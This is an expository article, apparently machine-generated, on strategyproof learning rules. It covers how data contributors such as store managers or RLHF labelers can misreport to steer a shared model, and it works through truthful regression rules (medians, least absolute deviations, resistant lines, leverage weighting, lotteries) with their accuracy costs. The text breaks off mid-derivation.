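# Training data contributors who misreport to steer a shared model

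## What does it mean to misreport data in order to steer a model?

Many statistical models learn from data supplied by people or organisations with a stake in what the finished model does. These contributors can sometimes get a model they like better by supplying data that differ from what they believe or prefer. Researchers treat this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which self-interested people do best by revealing what they know.

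The usual example is Zara, the Spanish clothing chain. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes how the company used to divide its stock among stores. Every week each store manager received a list of the articles in the central warehouse, without the quantities, and sent back a request for every size. A warehouse team then reduced the requests to fit the stock. Managers' rewards depended mainly on their own stores' sales, so a manager who expected a popular article to run short had good reason to request more than the store needed. Zara later moved to a computed process, which *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (Caro, Gallien and colleagues, 2010) credits with raising sales by 3–4 percent across 1,500 stores. The new process used past sales and the managers' requests to forecast demand, so an inflated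 request could now distort the forecast.

*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) states that managers frequently inflated their requests when popular items were scarce, and other papers describe the evidence as ample. Caro and Gallien made a more careful claim, which was about the older manual process. They said they "believe" that managers over-requested, and they reasoned from the managers' incentives. The case is good evidence of a motive, but weaker evidence of how far anyone moved a fitted model.

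### Contributors, reports and rules

In the formal version, an analyst first announces a learning rule, a procedure that turns any set of reports into a model. Each contributor then submits a report, which may or may not match their private information, and is affected by the resulting model. The contributor's utility, a number for how much they like the outcome, depends on the fitted model and their true private information. Economists call the contributor an agent and the learning rule a mechanism.

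*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) studies a regression problem in which contributor i has public features x_i, which nobody can fake, and a private label y_i. The contributor reports some label ỹ_i, and the rule fits a line, or a plane when there are more features, to all the reports. Contributor i cares only about the prediction at x_i and wants it as close as possible to y_i.

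The private information that a contributor misreports can be an opinion. *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of a search company that hires people to score web pages against queries. For the query "jaguar", a rater who loves animals may give the car maker's site an absurdly low score, hoping to lift the pages about the cat. A car enthusiast who expects this may give the site an absurdly high score. An honest score would match the rater's own opinion of what a good search engine would return, but both raters deliberately report a different opinion from the one they hold.

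### The mean and the median

The simplest model is a single number. Suppose three contributors have true values of 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the published number to be near their own. Fitting by least squares gives the mean, which is 5. If the third contributor reports 21 instead of 9, the mean rises to 9, which is that contributor's true value.

The sum of squared errors against the true values has risen from 26 to 74. The analyst doesn't see this, because 9 is the best least-squares fit to the reported numbers. The contributor at 2 can respond to the 21 by reporting −19, which brings the mean down to 2. If there is no limit on what people may report, the two can keep doing this indefinitely.

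Now suppose the analyst publishes the median, which is 4. None of the contributors can gain by lying. If the contributor at 9 reports any number that is 4 or more, the median stays at 4, and any lower report pulls it further from 9. The contributor at 2 can only leave the median unchanged or push it up, further from 2. The contributor at 4 already has the ideal result.

When the number of contributors is even, the textbook median averages the two middle values, which again lets a contributor gain by misreporting. With contributors at 4 and 9, the average is 6.5, but the contributor at 9 can report 14 to move it to 9. Chen and colleagues therefore always take the lower of the two middle values, or always the upper.

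Removing the incentive to misreport increases error even in this toy case. The median's squared error is 29 and the mean's is 26, a ratio of about 1.12. The worst such ratio over all possible data is the rule's approximation ratio, which is at least 1 when it compares errors. Some rules extend the median's protection against misreporting to fitting lines and planes, but they lose some accuracy, and how much depends on the model.

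### Strategyproofness and welfare

A learning rule is strategyproof if no contributor can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Contributors therefore don't need to guess what the others will do, or to trust them. The median is strategyproof, for example, but the mean is not.

Under a group-strategyproof rule, no group can misreport so that some member gains and none loses. The median is also group-strategyproof. To raise the result above 4, either the contributor at 2 or the contributor at 4 would have to report a value above 4, and both of them would be worse off.

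A rule can prevent anyone from gaining by lying alone but still let a group gain by lying together. In an overview of their work, Chen and colleagues describe a rule for two contributors that draws the line through (x₁, ỹ₂) and (x₂, ỹ₁), so that each person's prediction is the other person's report. Neither can change their own prediction, so neither can gain by lying alone. But if they agree to report each other's true labels, both get a perfect prediction.

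Exact strategyproofness is sometimes too strong a requirement, particularly when the rule has to estimate what people want from a limited number of noisy answers. Under an ε-strategyproof rule, a contributor can gain at most ε by misreporting, measured in that contributor's own utility, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

A rule may also use chance. A random dictatorship picks one contributor by a fixed lottery and follows that contributor's report. Contributors gain nothing by lying, since their reports count only if they are picked. A randomised rule is strategyproof in expectation if misreporting never improves a contributor's average outcome, though a lie may still help in some draws and hurt in others. On the values 2, 4 and 9, a lottery with equal odds has an expected squared error of 52, twice that of the mean.

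None of these properties guarantees that a rule is useful. For example, a rule that always publishes 7, whatever anyone reports, is strategyproof. So researchers also measure social welfare, the sum or average of the contributors' true utilities from the model. The approximation ratio for welfare is the welfare a rule achieves divided by the best achievable welfare, so it is at most 1, whereas the ratio for errors is at least 1.

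### Comparisons in place of numbers

With language models, the reports are usually comparisons, because people struggle to give a paragraph a meaningful score but can usually say which of two is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to tune a model on such judgements, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that they have already trained on good example answers. People called labelers look at a prompt with two of the model's answers and pick the better one, and their picks form a preference dataset. The developers use this dataset to fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer. They then adjust the language model's policy, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, so that its answers score highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it began,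 because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike the text that labelers judged.

The link between picks and scores is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The chance that a contributor picks one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, about 73 percent when the first option's reward is higher by 1, and about 95 percent when it is higher by 3. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed picks most probable.

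The formula also shows how a labeler can exaggerate over many comparisons, though not in a single one, where the only choice is A or B. A labeler whose true advantage for A is 1 would pick A in about 73 of 100 similar comparisons. By picking A in 95 instead, the labeler produces the record of someone who prefers A three times as strongly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) says a labeler misreports when they answer as though they had a different reward function from their true one. This definition applies to a labeler's whole pattern of answers. It excludes flipping single labels afterward, because a labeler who did that might only be correcting noise in their own answers. Labelers care about the reward model only as a means to a final policy that does well by their true rewards. The paper shows that labelers can gain by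 misreporting under existing methods.

When labelers disagree, fitting one reward model to all their choices requires some way of resolving the disagreement. Rawat describes the result as a hidden rule for combining preferences. The fitting method therefore determines how the labelers' preferences are combined, just as the choice between mean and median determined how the three numbers were combined.

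### Other people who supply false data

False data can come from people with quite different motives, and the remedies differ accordingly.

An attacker wants the model to fail, while a strategic contributor wants it to come out a certain way. Chen and colleagues place strategic contributors midway between random noise and attackers, and they think that planning for attackers is often too pessimistic. If the rule makes honesty the best way to get near the model they want, strategic contributors have no reason to send false data. That doesn't deter someone whose goal is damage, so researchers who study attackers look for methods that tolerate bad data, commonly assuming that only a limited fraction of the data is bad. The analyst may not be able to tell from the record which kind of person sent it, since a report of 21 could come from either.

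Careless annotators have no goal for the model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labelers answer without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. The resulting noise does not average out. In two RLHF datasets, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

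Dataset builders have ways to catch inattentive labelers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the preference dataset Community Alignment, made 9.4 percent of the tasks in its training phase attention tests, asked for written reasons behind 28 percent of the later annotations, and removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. Checks like these probably do little against a strategic labeler, who reads attentively, answers consistently and can write a sensible justification for the false choice.

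In *Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2018), contributors don't care what the fitted model looks like, but they may distort their answers to protect their privacy, because the published model could reveal something about them. The remedy is to add noise to the published model, which limits how much anyone can infer about a single person, and to pay each person according to how well their report agrees with what the other reports predict. The privacy guarantee has to leave out each person's own payment, because covering it would mean the payment could barely respond to their report and so could not reward honesty.

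People in the last group want a better decision from the model as it stands, whereas a strategic contributor wants to change the model. In strategic classification, people alter their own features to get that decision, as a loan applicant might by changing whatever the lender's software looks at. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (2022) treats this as a game between the designer of a classifier and the individuals it judges. *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* reports a field experiment with a custom app in Nairobi, in which decision rules trained to anticipate manipulation outperformed ordinary ones. Zara is a borderline case because the managers' requests seem to have entered each forecast as an input, and a manager could exploit that without changing the fitted formula.

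### What can be falsified, what the contributor wants, and whether money changes hands

Chen and colleagues sort research on strategic data by three questions, and the answers largely determine which results apply.

Most work on regression assumes that labels are private and features are public, so contributors can falsify only their labels. This assumption is reasonable when the analyst measures the features directly or can check them against a record. It is less reasonable when contributors report both the features and the labels themselves.

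Whether a rule is safe from misreporting can depend on what the contributors want. Dekel and colleagues prove that minimising the sum of absolute errors, the natural extension of the median, is group-strategyproof when each contributor cares about a single point. Contributors who care about many points at once require more complex rules. For randomised rules, Huang and colleagues find that the best possible guarantee also depends on whether contributors care about their absolute error or its square.

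Allowing payments makes many more rules possible, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for RLHF. Rules also differ in how strongly they guarantee that honesty is the best choice. Cummings and colleagues pay their contributors and still obtain only an approximate equilibrium, in which honesty is close to the best choice for most people if the others are mostly honest too. Under a strategyproof rule, no one can do better than to be honest, whatever the others do. The researchers who rebuilt Zara's distribution suggested, in a passage that Dekel and colleagues quote, that the company might in time reward managers for accurate forecasts as well as for sales.

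## Which regression rules make honest labels the best strategy?

The best-understood case is regression with public features and private labels, where each contributor cares only about the prediction at their own features. Contributors' preferences need only be what economists call single-peaked, meaning that the true label is the best outcome and, on either side of it, a closer prediction is never worse. Contributors may therefore mind overshoots more than undershoots.

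These preferences make sense when an error in either direction hurts the contributor. *Strategic behavior in regressions* (Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz, 2012) describes a corporation whose divisions report their spending. Head office compares each division's reported spending with its size to set next year's budgets. A division that has overspent fears punishment for poor performance, and one that has underspent fears a smaller budget or harder targets, so both want the fitted line to run close to their true figure.

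Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have the features x = 0, 1 and 2 and the true labels 0, 0 and 3. Least squares fits the line y = 1.5x − 0.5, which misses all three labels. Each of them could correct their own prediction by misreporting while the other two stay honest:

| Contributor | x | True label | Least-squares prediction | Report that makes the prediction exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
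| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Cleo | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

If Cleo reports 3.6, the line becomes y = 1.8x − 0.6, and Ana's error grows from 0.5 to 0.6 and Ben's from 1 to 1.2. If all three send the false reports in the table, the predictions become −1.1, 0.4 and 1.9. Ben's error shrinks, but Ana and Cleo are each off by 1.1, more than twice their error when everyone is honest.

Exaggeration works because squared error penalises large misses heavily, so a label pulls the line towards it more strongly the further away it lies. Dekel and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with every convex loss that eventually grows faster than any linear function. Under such a loss, any contributor whose prediction misses their true label can gain by lying, provided that some permitted model could have predicted that label. A large enough exaggeration moves the prediction to the true label or past it.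 Because the prediction changes continuously with the report, some report between the true label and that exaggeration makes the prediction match the true label exactly.

### Why minimising absolute error is truthful

Least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors, fits y = 1.5x to the same data. The line passes through Ana's and Cleo's points and misses Ben's by 1.5. Its squared error is 2.25, against 1.5 for least squares, but nobody can gain by lying. Ana and Cleo already have perfect predictions. Ben would like a lower line, but moving either end by one unit moves the middle by only half a unit, so the line with the smallest total absolute error runs through the two outer points whatever Ben reports.

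With absolute error, a label's influence on the line depends on which side it is on, not how far away it is, so changing a label has no effect if it stays on the same side. A contributor can therefore move the line only by reporting a label on the other side, which moves their prediction away from their true label.

Dekel and colleagues turn this idea into a proof that also covers coalitions. It applies to curves as well as lines, provided that a blend of any two permitted models is also permitted. Suppose some people lie, the fitted model changes from f to g, and none of the liars ends up with a prediction further from their true label. The proof shows that this is impossible:

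1. Assume that each liar reported exactly what g predicts for them. This loses no generality, because moving a report onto the fitted model leaves that model the best fit.
2. Take a small step from f towards g, by blending a little of g into f. Since g is no worse than f for any liar, the step brings each liar's prediction closer to the true label and to the false report by the same distance, or leaves it where it was. Everyone else's label is the same in both data sets. The step therefore changes the total error on the honest data and on the reported data by the same amount.
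3. The model f is the best fit to the honest data, so the step can't reduce the total error there. It therefore can't reduce the total error on the reported data either.
4. Total absolute error is convex, so if g fitted the reported data better than f, even a small step towards g would have reduced the error. Hence f and g fit the reported data equally well, and only the tie-breaking rule could have chosen g over f.

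Dekel and colleagues close this last gap with a tie-breaking rule that chooses the smallest of the tied models, measuring size by the integral of the squared predictions. If the rule chose g over f on the reported data, g is no larger than f. If f and g were different, a blend of them would be smaller than f and, by steps 2 to 4, would fit the honest data just as well. The rule would then have chosen the blend on the honest data, but it chose f, so f and g must be the same model. Any lie that does change the model therefore leaves at least one liar strictly worse off.

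If the analyst chooses less carefully among tied models, contributors can again have an incentive to lie. Suppose two more people join Ben at x = 1, both with a true label of 0. Every line through (1, 0) with a slope between 0 and 3 then has the same total error. An analyst who takes the middle slope, 1.5, predicts 1.5 for Cleo. If Cleo reports 6, the tied slopes run from 0 to 6, the middle one is 3, and Cleo gets a prediction of exactly 3. Under the smallest-model rule, the line is y = 0 whatever Cleo reports, which is a poor result for Cleo but not one that lying can improve. Other measures of size also work, as long as they are strictly convex and the analyst fixes them in advance.

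Losses that grow more slowly than absolute error can fail too. In an example from the same paper, four people have true values of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the analyst publishes the number that minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors. The honest result is 2. If the person at 6 reports 4, the result becomes 4, which is closer to 6. This time the person gains by understating, because the false report creates a cluster at 4 and the analyst's rule places the result there.

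### Weights and penalties

Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that minimise

Σ wᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + h(f),

where the weight wᵢ may depend on the public features but not on the reported labels, and h is a convex penalty on the model itself. Analysts often add such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. The proof barely changes. In step 2, each person's change in error gets multiplied by the same weight in both data sets, and the penalty cancels because it doesn't depend on the labels. If the penalty is strictly convex, the best model is unique and the analyst needs no rule for ties.

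In the three-person example, the line would pass through Ben's point only if his weight were more than twice Ana's or Cleo's. Huang and colleagues choose weights to limit the loss of accuracy.

A penalty equal to half the square of the slope changes the fitted line to y = x. Cleo now gets a prediction of 2 and would like 3, but reporting 3.6 or 100 instead of 3 would not change the line.

Chen and colleagues also say that contributors can manipulate quantile regression, which weights errors differently for labels above and below the line. In their 20-point example, a contributor gains by reporting an enormous label. This conflicts with their own theorem. If u is the label minus the prediction, the quantile loss is qu when u is positive and (1 − q)|u| when it is negative. Both cases equal ½|u| + (q − ½)u. The first term is half the absolute error. The second is linear in the prediction, so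 its sum over all contributors acts as a convex penalty on the model. Quantile regression with a fixed rule for ties should therefore be truthful too, and the example is probably mistaken unless it depends on how the software broke a tie.

### Moulin's generalised medians

When the model is a single number, economists know exactly which rules are strategyproof, meaning that no contributor can gain by misreporting. As Chen and colleagues report, Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that every strategyproof rule that treats n contributors alike is a generalised median. The analyst fixes n + 1 numbers in advance, called phantoms, and publishes the median of the reports and phantoms together. If three contributors truthfully report 2, 4 and 9, and the phantoms are 0, 6, 7 and 10, the result is 6. Phantoms can also be infinite, and placing two at minus infinity and two at plus infinity gives the ordinary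 median of three reports.

Phantoms behave like data points that nobody can change. Each finite phantom adds a term to the penalty h for its distance from the published number, and infinite phantoms add a linear term. The weighted and penalised version of absolute error therefore includes all of Moulin's rules.

Moulin's result also gives a test for any regression rule. Hold everyone else's reports fixed. The rule is strategyproof if and only if each contributor's prediction is always

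median(yᵢ, ℓᵢ, hᵢ),

where yᵢ is the contributor's report and the limits ℓᵢ and hᵢ depend only on the features and the other people's reports. A contributor whose true label lies between the limits gets exactly that prediction by being honest, and anyone else gets the nearer limit, which is the best prediction they could obtain.

With the slope penalty, Cleo's limits are −2 and 2. Under plain least absolute deviations, Ana and Cleo have no limits, and both of Ben's limits are 1.5, so Ben has no influence. Least squares fails the test because it gives Cleo five-sixths of whatever Cleo reports.

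Chen and colleagues could not turn this test into a formula for every truthful regression rule. When the outcome is a single number, all contributors share it, but in regression they get different predictions that must all lie on the same line. This makes it hard to satisfy the conditions for every contributor at once.

### Resistant lines

Some truthful rules also use the median but don't minimise an error. One is the resistant line, which the statistician John Tukey proposed in the 1970s to protect against outliers. The analyst divides contributors into left, middle and right groups according to their features, then finds the line for which the median residual (the label minus the prediction) is zero in both the left and right groups. The middle group's labels don't affect the line.

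Perote and colleagues explain how to compute it when the outer groups have odd numbers of members. The analyst connects every left point to every right point and finds the median angle for each left point. The fitted line is the connecting line whose angle is the median of those medians. With Ana on the left, Ben in the middle and Cleo on the right, there is only one connecting line, so the answer is again y = 1.5x.

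Honesty is the best strategy for much the same reason as with absolute error. If a contributor's true label lies above the line, reporting an even higher one changes nothing. Reporting a label below the line may move the line, but only downwards, away from the true label. Contributors whose points support the line can move it either way, but it already predicts their labels perfectly.

Perote Peña and Perote Peña (2003), in *Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression*, placed the resistant line in a larger family, clockwise repeated medians, which they described as immune to manipulation. These rules also take medians of the angles between two sets of contributors, but the sets don't have to lie on opposite sides. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof in the published 2004 version. In one of their counterexamples, a contributor at x = 4 with a true label of 3 gets a prediction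 of 1. Reporting 1.8 instead raises the prediction to 1.8, because the lower report changes the angles so that the rule chooses a different pair of points.

Under the corrected theorem of Chen and colleagues, the two sets must be identical, lie on opposite sides of a vertical line, or have no members in common, with just one person in one of them. In the last case, the fitted line always passes through that person's point, so the rule is close to a dictatorship. All the rules that meet these conditions are generalised resistant lines. Such a rule takes two sets on opposite sides of a vertical line and fits a regression line so that the residual of a chosen rank in each set is zero, such as the second smallest on the left and the fifth smallest on the right.

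### From lines to planes

Chen and colleagues extend these rules to any number of features. With two features, the model is a plane, and each contributor's features give a point on a map. The analyst chooses three groups such that no straight line on the map crosses the areas of all three, then finds the plane for which the residual at a chosen rank in each group is zero. The proof that exactly one such plane exists uses ideas from work on the ham sandwich theorem, which shows that a single flat cut can halve three objects at once.

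To prove that the rule is truthful, suppose some contributors lie and the plane changes. The old and new planes meet along a straight line, if they meet at all, and on the map that line misses at least one group, so one plane is above the other throughout that group. Say the new plane is higher, and the rule sets the group's kth smallest residual to zero. At least k honest labels in the group were at or below the old plane. If none of them belonged to a liar, all k would now be strictly below the new plane, and the kth smallest residual would be negative, which the rule doesn't allow. So at least one belonged to a liar, whose prediction was already at or above their true label and is now further above it. If the new plane is lower, the same argument works in reverse.

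The groups must depend only on features, because a contributor might gain by changing groups if labels helped decide group membership. Chen and colleagues don't know whether, with two or more features, the analyst can always find suitable groups that each contain a reasonable share of the contributors. If the groups are small, most contributors' labels are ignored.

The two-person rule that swaps reports prevents individuals, but not pairs, from gaining by misreporting. Chen and colleagues construct similar rules for any number of contributors, in which each report can only rotate the line around the reporter's own position. A contributor therefore loses nothing by choosing whatever report suits a friend, and unless the rule ignores all reports, two people can sometimes exploit this.

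### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees all depend on correct features. Suppose Ben honestly reports a label of 0 but claims to be at x = 3 instead of x = 1. The analyst now sees points at 0, 2 and 3, with labels 0, 3 and 0, and least absolute deviations fits y = 0, which is exactly what Ben wants at x = 1. Cleo's point is now in the middle, so Cleo's label has no influence on the fit, which misses it by 3. Checking Ben's label would not reveal the manipulation, because only the reported x is false.

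Whether honesty is the best strategy also depends on what contributors want. Dekel and colleagues give the example of internet providers that report their capacity. More traffic brings in more revenue, but too much overloads them, so they want an allocation close to what they can handle. A store manager like those at Zara may instead want as much stock as possible. If Cleo is like that manager, least absolute deviations doesn't prevent misreporting, since Cleo can report 1,000 and get a prediction of 1,000. The slope penalty would limit the prediction to 2, but Cleo would still have a reason to report 2 if the true label were 1.

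Contributors may also care about predictions for other people. Suppose Cleo and Ben belong to the same firm, and Cleo wants to minimise the sum of their squared errors. If Cleo is honest, the sum is 2.25, all of it Ben's. If Cleo reports 2.4, the line becomes y = 1.2x and the sum falls to 1.8. Cleo's own prediction gets worse, as the theorem implies it must, but Cleo prefers this result because the sum is smaller. A similar problem arises when one contributor supplies several examples.

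A side payment could have the same effect even if Cleo cares only about Cleo's own prediction. The lie raises Cleo's squared error by 0.36 and lowers Ben's by 0.81. If each of them values a unit of squared error at one euro, Ben could pay Cleo 50 cents to report 2.4 and both would be better off. Group-strategyproofness doesn't cover coalitions whose members pay each other.

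## How much accuracy does a truthful regression rule give up?

The price of strategyproofness in regression is a truthful rule's approximation ratio for squared error. This is the worst-case ratio of the rule's total squared error on the true labels to the total squared error of least squares fitted to those labels.

This sets a demanding standard, because contributors would have a reason to falsify their labels if the analyst announced least squares. It also rules out trivial rules that ignore the reports. If some model fits the true labels perfectly, the denominator is zero, so a rule can have a finite ratio only if it finds that model, which requires using the reports.

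### Fitting a single number

For a single number, the median has a price of 2. Suppose m + 1 contributors have a true value of 0 and m have a true value of 1. The median is 0 and its squared error is m. The mean is m/(2m + 1) and its squared error is m(m + 1)/(2m + 1). The ratio of the two errors is

(2m + 1)/(m + 1),

which is 1.5 with three contributors, about 1.91 with 21, and closer and closer to 2 as the number grows.

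The median's total squared error is never more than twice the mean's, because the median of any set of numbers lies within one standard deviation of the mean. For n numbers, publishing a value other than the mean adds n times the squared distance between that value and the mean to the total squared error. When that distance is one standard deviation, the added error equals the mean's total squared error, so the total doubles.

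A phantom at 0.5, halfway between the two groups, would help with these data. But the analyst has to fix the phantoms in advance, and if the groups were at 10 and 11 instead, it would not help. Feldman and Wilf (2011) prove in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* that no deterministic (non-random) truthful rule can guarantee a total squared error below twice the minimum.

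### The gap for lines and planes

For regression, the price was unclear for years. Chen and colleagues proved in 2018 that least absolute deviations has a price of at most n, the number of contributors. Write r for its errors and r* for the errors of least squares. Then

Σ rᵢ² ≤ (Σ |rᵢ|)² ≤ (Σ |r*ᵢ|)² ≤ n Σ r*ᵢ².

The middle step holds because least absolute deviations minimises the sum of absolute errors, and the last is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

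They also proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee an error less than twice that of least squares. In their example, several people have a label of 0 and one person far to the right has a label of Y. The far person is placed so that any change in Y moves their own least-squares prediction by exactly half as much. The least-squares error is then Y²/2, and the best line through the far point has an error of Y². Under any strategyproof rule, the far person's prediction is the median of Y and two limits that the others' reports determine. If the upper limit is above 0, setting Y equal to it forces the line through the far point, so the error is at least Y², twice that of least squares. If there is no upper limit, a large enough Y has the same effect. If the upper limit is 0 or less, setting Y to 1 leaves the prediction at or below 0, so the error is at least 1, compared with ½ for least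 squares.

For a chain with 1,500 stores, these results left the best truthful rule's worst-case error between 2 and 1,500 times the minimum possible error. A better analysis of least absolute deviations would not have closed this gap, because the rule's worst-case error ratio does grow with n, as *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) also reports.

Suppose a company fits the one-coefficient model y = βx to its divisions, where x is a division's size. One large division has x = 9 and a label of 9, and ten small ones have x = 1 and a label of 0. Least squares sets β to about 0.89, with a squared error of 8.9. Under least absolute deviations, raising β from 0 to 1 would reduce the large division's error by 9 but increase the small ones' total error by 10, so β stays at 0. The squared error is then 81, or 9.1 times the minimum. With m small divisions,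 as the large one's size and label approach m from below, the ratio approaches m + 1, the number of contributors.

### Weighting by leverage

Huang and colleagues closed the gap between the known upper and lower bounds in September 2026. They showed that the best truthful deterministic rule has, in the worst case, d + 1 times the lowest possible error, where d is the number of coefficients the analyst fits, including the intercept. This ratio is 2 for a single number, 3 for a straight line and 11 for a model with ten coefficients, however many people contribute.

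Their rule still minimises absolute errors but weights them by leverage. A contributor's leverage τᵢ is the share of any change in their label that least squares passes into their own prediction. If X is the table of everyone's features, with a column of ones for the intercept, and xᵢ is contributor i's row, then

τᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

Each contributor's leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on public features. The leverages of all contributors add up to d. With Ana, Ben and Cleo at x = 0, 1 and 2, the leverages are 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6, which add up to 2 because the model fits a slope and an intercept.

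The rule chooses the model f that minimises

Σ √τᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

and breaks ties in favour of the smallest sum of squared coefficients. It is group-strategyproof because the weights don't depend on the labels. In the company example, the large division has a leverage of 81/91 and each small one has 1/91, so the large division's error gets nine times the weight. The rule sets β to 1, and the squared error falls from 81 to 10, only 1.12 times the minimum.

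The proof that the accuracy loss is at most d + 1 treats a list of n errors as a vector in n-dimensional space. The possible lists of predictions fill a flat d-dimensional region, L.

1. Any list of errors splits into a part inside L and a part perpendicular to it. Changing the coefficients moves the predictions only within L, so every model has the same perpendicular part, which is r*, the list of least-squares errors. By Pythagoras, the rule's squared error is therefore the least-squares error plus the squared length of the inside part.
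2. An error of 1 for contributor i alone has an inside part of length √τᵢ. For any list of errors, the inside part is therefore no longer than the weighted sum Σ √τᵢ |rᵢ|.
3. The rule minimises this weighted sum, so its value is no greater than it would be for the least-squares errors, Σ √τᵢ |r*ᵢ|.
4. By Cauchy–Schwarz, Σ √τᵢ |r*ᵢ| is at most √(Σ τᵢ) times the length of r*. Since the leverages add up to d, this is √d times the length of r*.

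The squared length of the inside part is therefore at most d times the least-squares error, so the total is at most d + 1 times that error. If every weight were 1, the squared weights in step 4 would add up to n instead of d.

The result also covers models with restricted coefficients, as long as any blend of two permitted models is also permitted. If the permitted models vary in only k independent directions, the analyst computes leverage for those directions, and the rule's error is at most k + 1 times the lowest error a permitted model can achieve.

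According to the paper's statement on AI use, the researchers proposed the weighted rule and ChatGPT derived the d + 1 guarantee.

### Why no deterministic rule does better

The rule can reach its worst case with very little data. Suppose three more people with a label of 0 join Ben at x = 1. Least squares fits y = 1.5x − 1, with a squared error of 3. The lines y = 0, y = 1.5x and y = 3x − 3 tie for the lowest weighted absolute error. The tie-breaking rule picks y = 0, which misses Cleo's label by 3. Its squared error is 9, three times the minimum, and the other two lines do no better.

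Huang and colleagues show that no other truthful rule avoids this problem. Their proof uses d + 1 people whose features force their predictions to add up to zero. If their labels add up to t, their errors (label minus prediction) must also add up to t. Least squares gives each person an error of t/(d + 1), so its total squared error is t²/(d + 1).

Suppose contributors want to minimise their expected squared error, and take any truthful rule whose error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible error. If we lower one person's label by t, the labels add up to zero, so some model fits them perfectly and the rule must choose it. We then gradually raise that label back to its original value, with the person reporting it honestly throughout. Honest reporting is always best for that person, so the change in their report has no first-order effect on their expected loss. The loss therefore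 changes only through the true label, at a rate of twice the expected error. The person's final loss is twice the integral of their expected error as the label rises.

When the labels add up to s, so do the errors. If everyone's path went through the same data sets, the losses of all d + 1 people would add up to

2 ∫₀ᵗ s ds = t²,

which is d + 1 times the least-squares error. The paths actually differ, because each one changes a different person's label. The proof gets round this by averaging over a vast range of data sets, where the differences become negligible. Some data sets must therefore bring the ratio arbitrarily close to d + 1.

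The bound applies to any deterministic truthful rule, because such a rule is also truthful for contributors with squared losses. It also applies to any lottery among rules that are each strategyproof. For ordinary regression with an intercept, the equivalent design has d people at separate points and d² more at the average of those points. For a straight line, this puts one person at each end and four in the middle, as in the example with Ana, Cleo and the group at Ben's position.

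### What a lottery can gain

A randomised rule can do better if it only has to be strategyproof in expectation. Feldman and Wilf's rule publishes the mean with probability ½ and otherwise publishes the report of a randomly chosen contributor. On any data, always publishing a random contributor's report (a random dictatorship) has exactly twice the mean's expected squared error, so this mixture has exactly 1.5 times the mean's error. No truthful rule guarantees a lower ratio when contributors want to minimise their expected distance from the published number.

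Suppose the true values are 2, 4 and 9, and the person at 9 considers reporting 12. This would raise the mean from 5 to 6, which is 1 closer to 9. The rule publishes the mean half the time, so the average gain is ½. But with probability 1/6 the rule selects this person's report and publishes 12 instead of 9. This adds an error of 3, so the average loss is also ½ and cancels the gain.

If the person minds squared error, they gain by lying. When the rule publishes the mean, the lie reduces their squared error from 16 to 9, which lowers their average over all outcomes by 3.5. When the rule draws the false report, their squared error is 9 instead of 0, which raises that average by 1.5.

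The shape of the loss doesn't matter under a deterministic rule, because the contributor compares two certain predictions on the same side of the true label and prefers the closer one. A randomized rule makes the contributor weigh a likely small improvement against an unlikely large error, and contributors who rank all certain outcomes the same way can disagree about whether that risk is worth taking. Squared error makes a small exaggeration especially attractive, because a small error on a label that would otherwise fit perfectly adds almost nothing to the loss.

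The lottery also gives up protection against groups that coordinate their reports. If the person at 4 reports 2, their own expected error stays at 1.67, but the expected error of the person at 2 falls from 3 to 2.33.

### Partial interpolation

Huang and colleagues extend the lottery to regression with a method called partial interpolation. The analyst draws b contributors at random, requires the model to match their reports exactly, and within that constraint fits everyone's reports by least squares. The draw favours people whose features differ from one another. It picks the first person with probability proportional to leverage, reduces everyone else's leverage to the part that person doesn't cover, and repeats.

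When b is 0, the method is ordinary least squares. When b equals d, the chosen reports determine the whole model. *Unbiased estimates for linear regression via volume sampling* (2017) had already analysed that case for a different purpose, fitting a regression from as few labels as possible, and found an expected squared error of d + 1 times the minimum. For values in between, the price is at most

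(d + 1)/(d − b + 1),

so the analyst would like b to be small.

Truthfulness requires b to be at least d/2 on average. Suppose a contributor with leverage τ exaggerates by δ. The rule draws them with probability (b/d)τ, and they then lose δ by exaggerating. In the other draws, they can influence the least-squares part of the fit and gain at most ((d − b)/d)τδ on average. The expected loss is at least the expected gain if b ≥ d − b, which means b ≥ d/2.

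The best choice is therefore b = d/2. If d is odd, the analyst tosses a fair coin between the two nearest whole numbers, which for a single number gives the lottery of Feldman and Wilf. The resulting price is

2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1),

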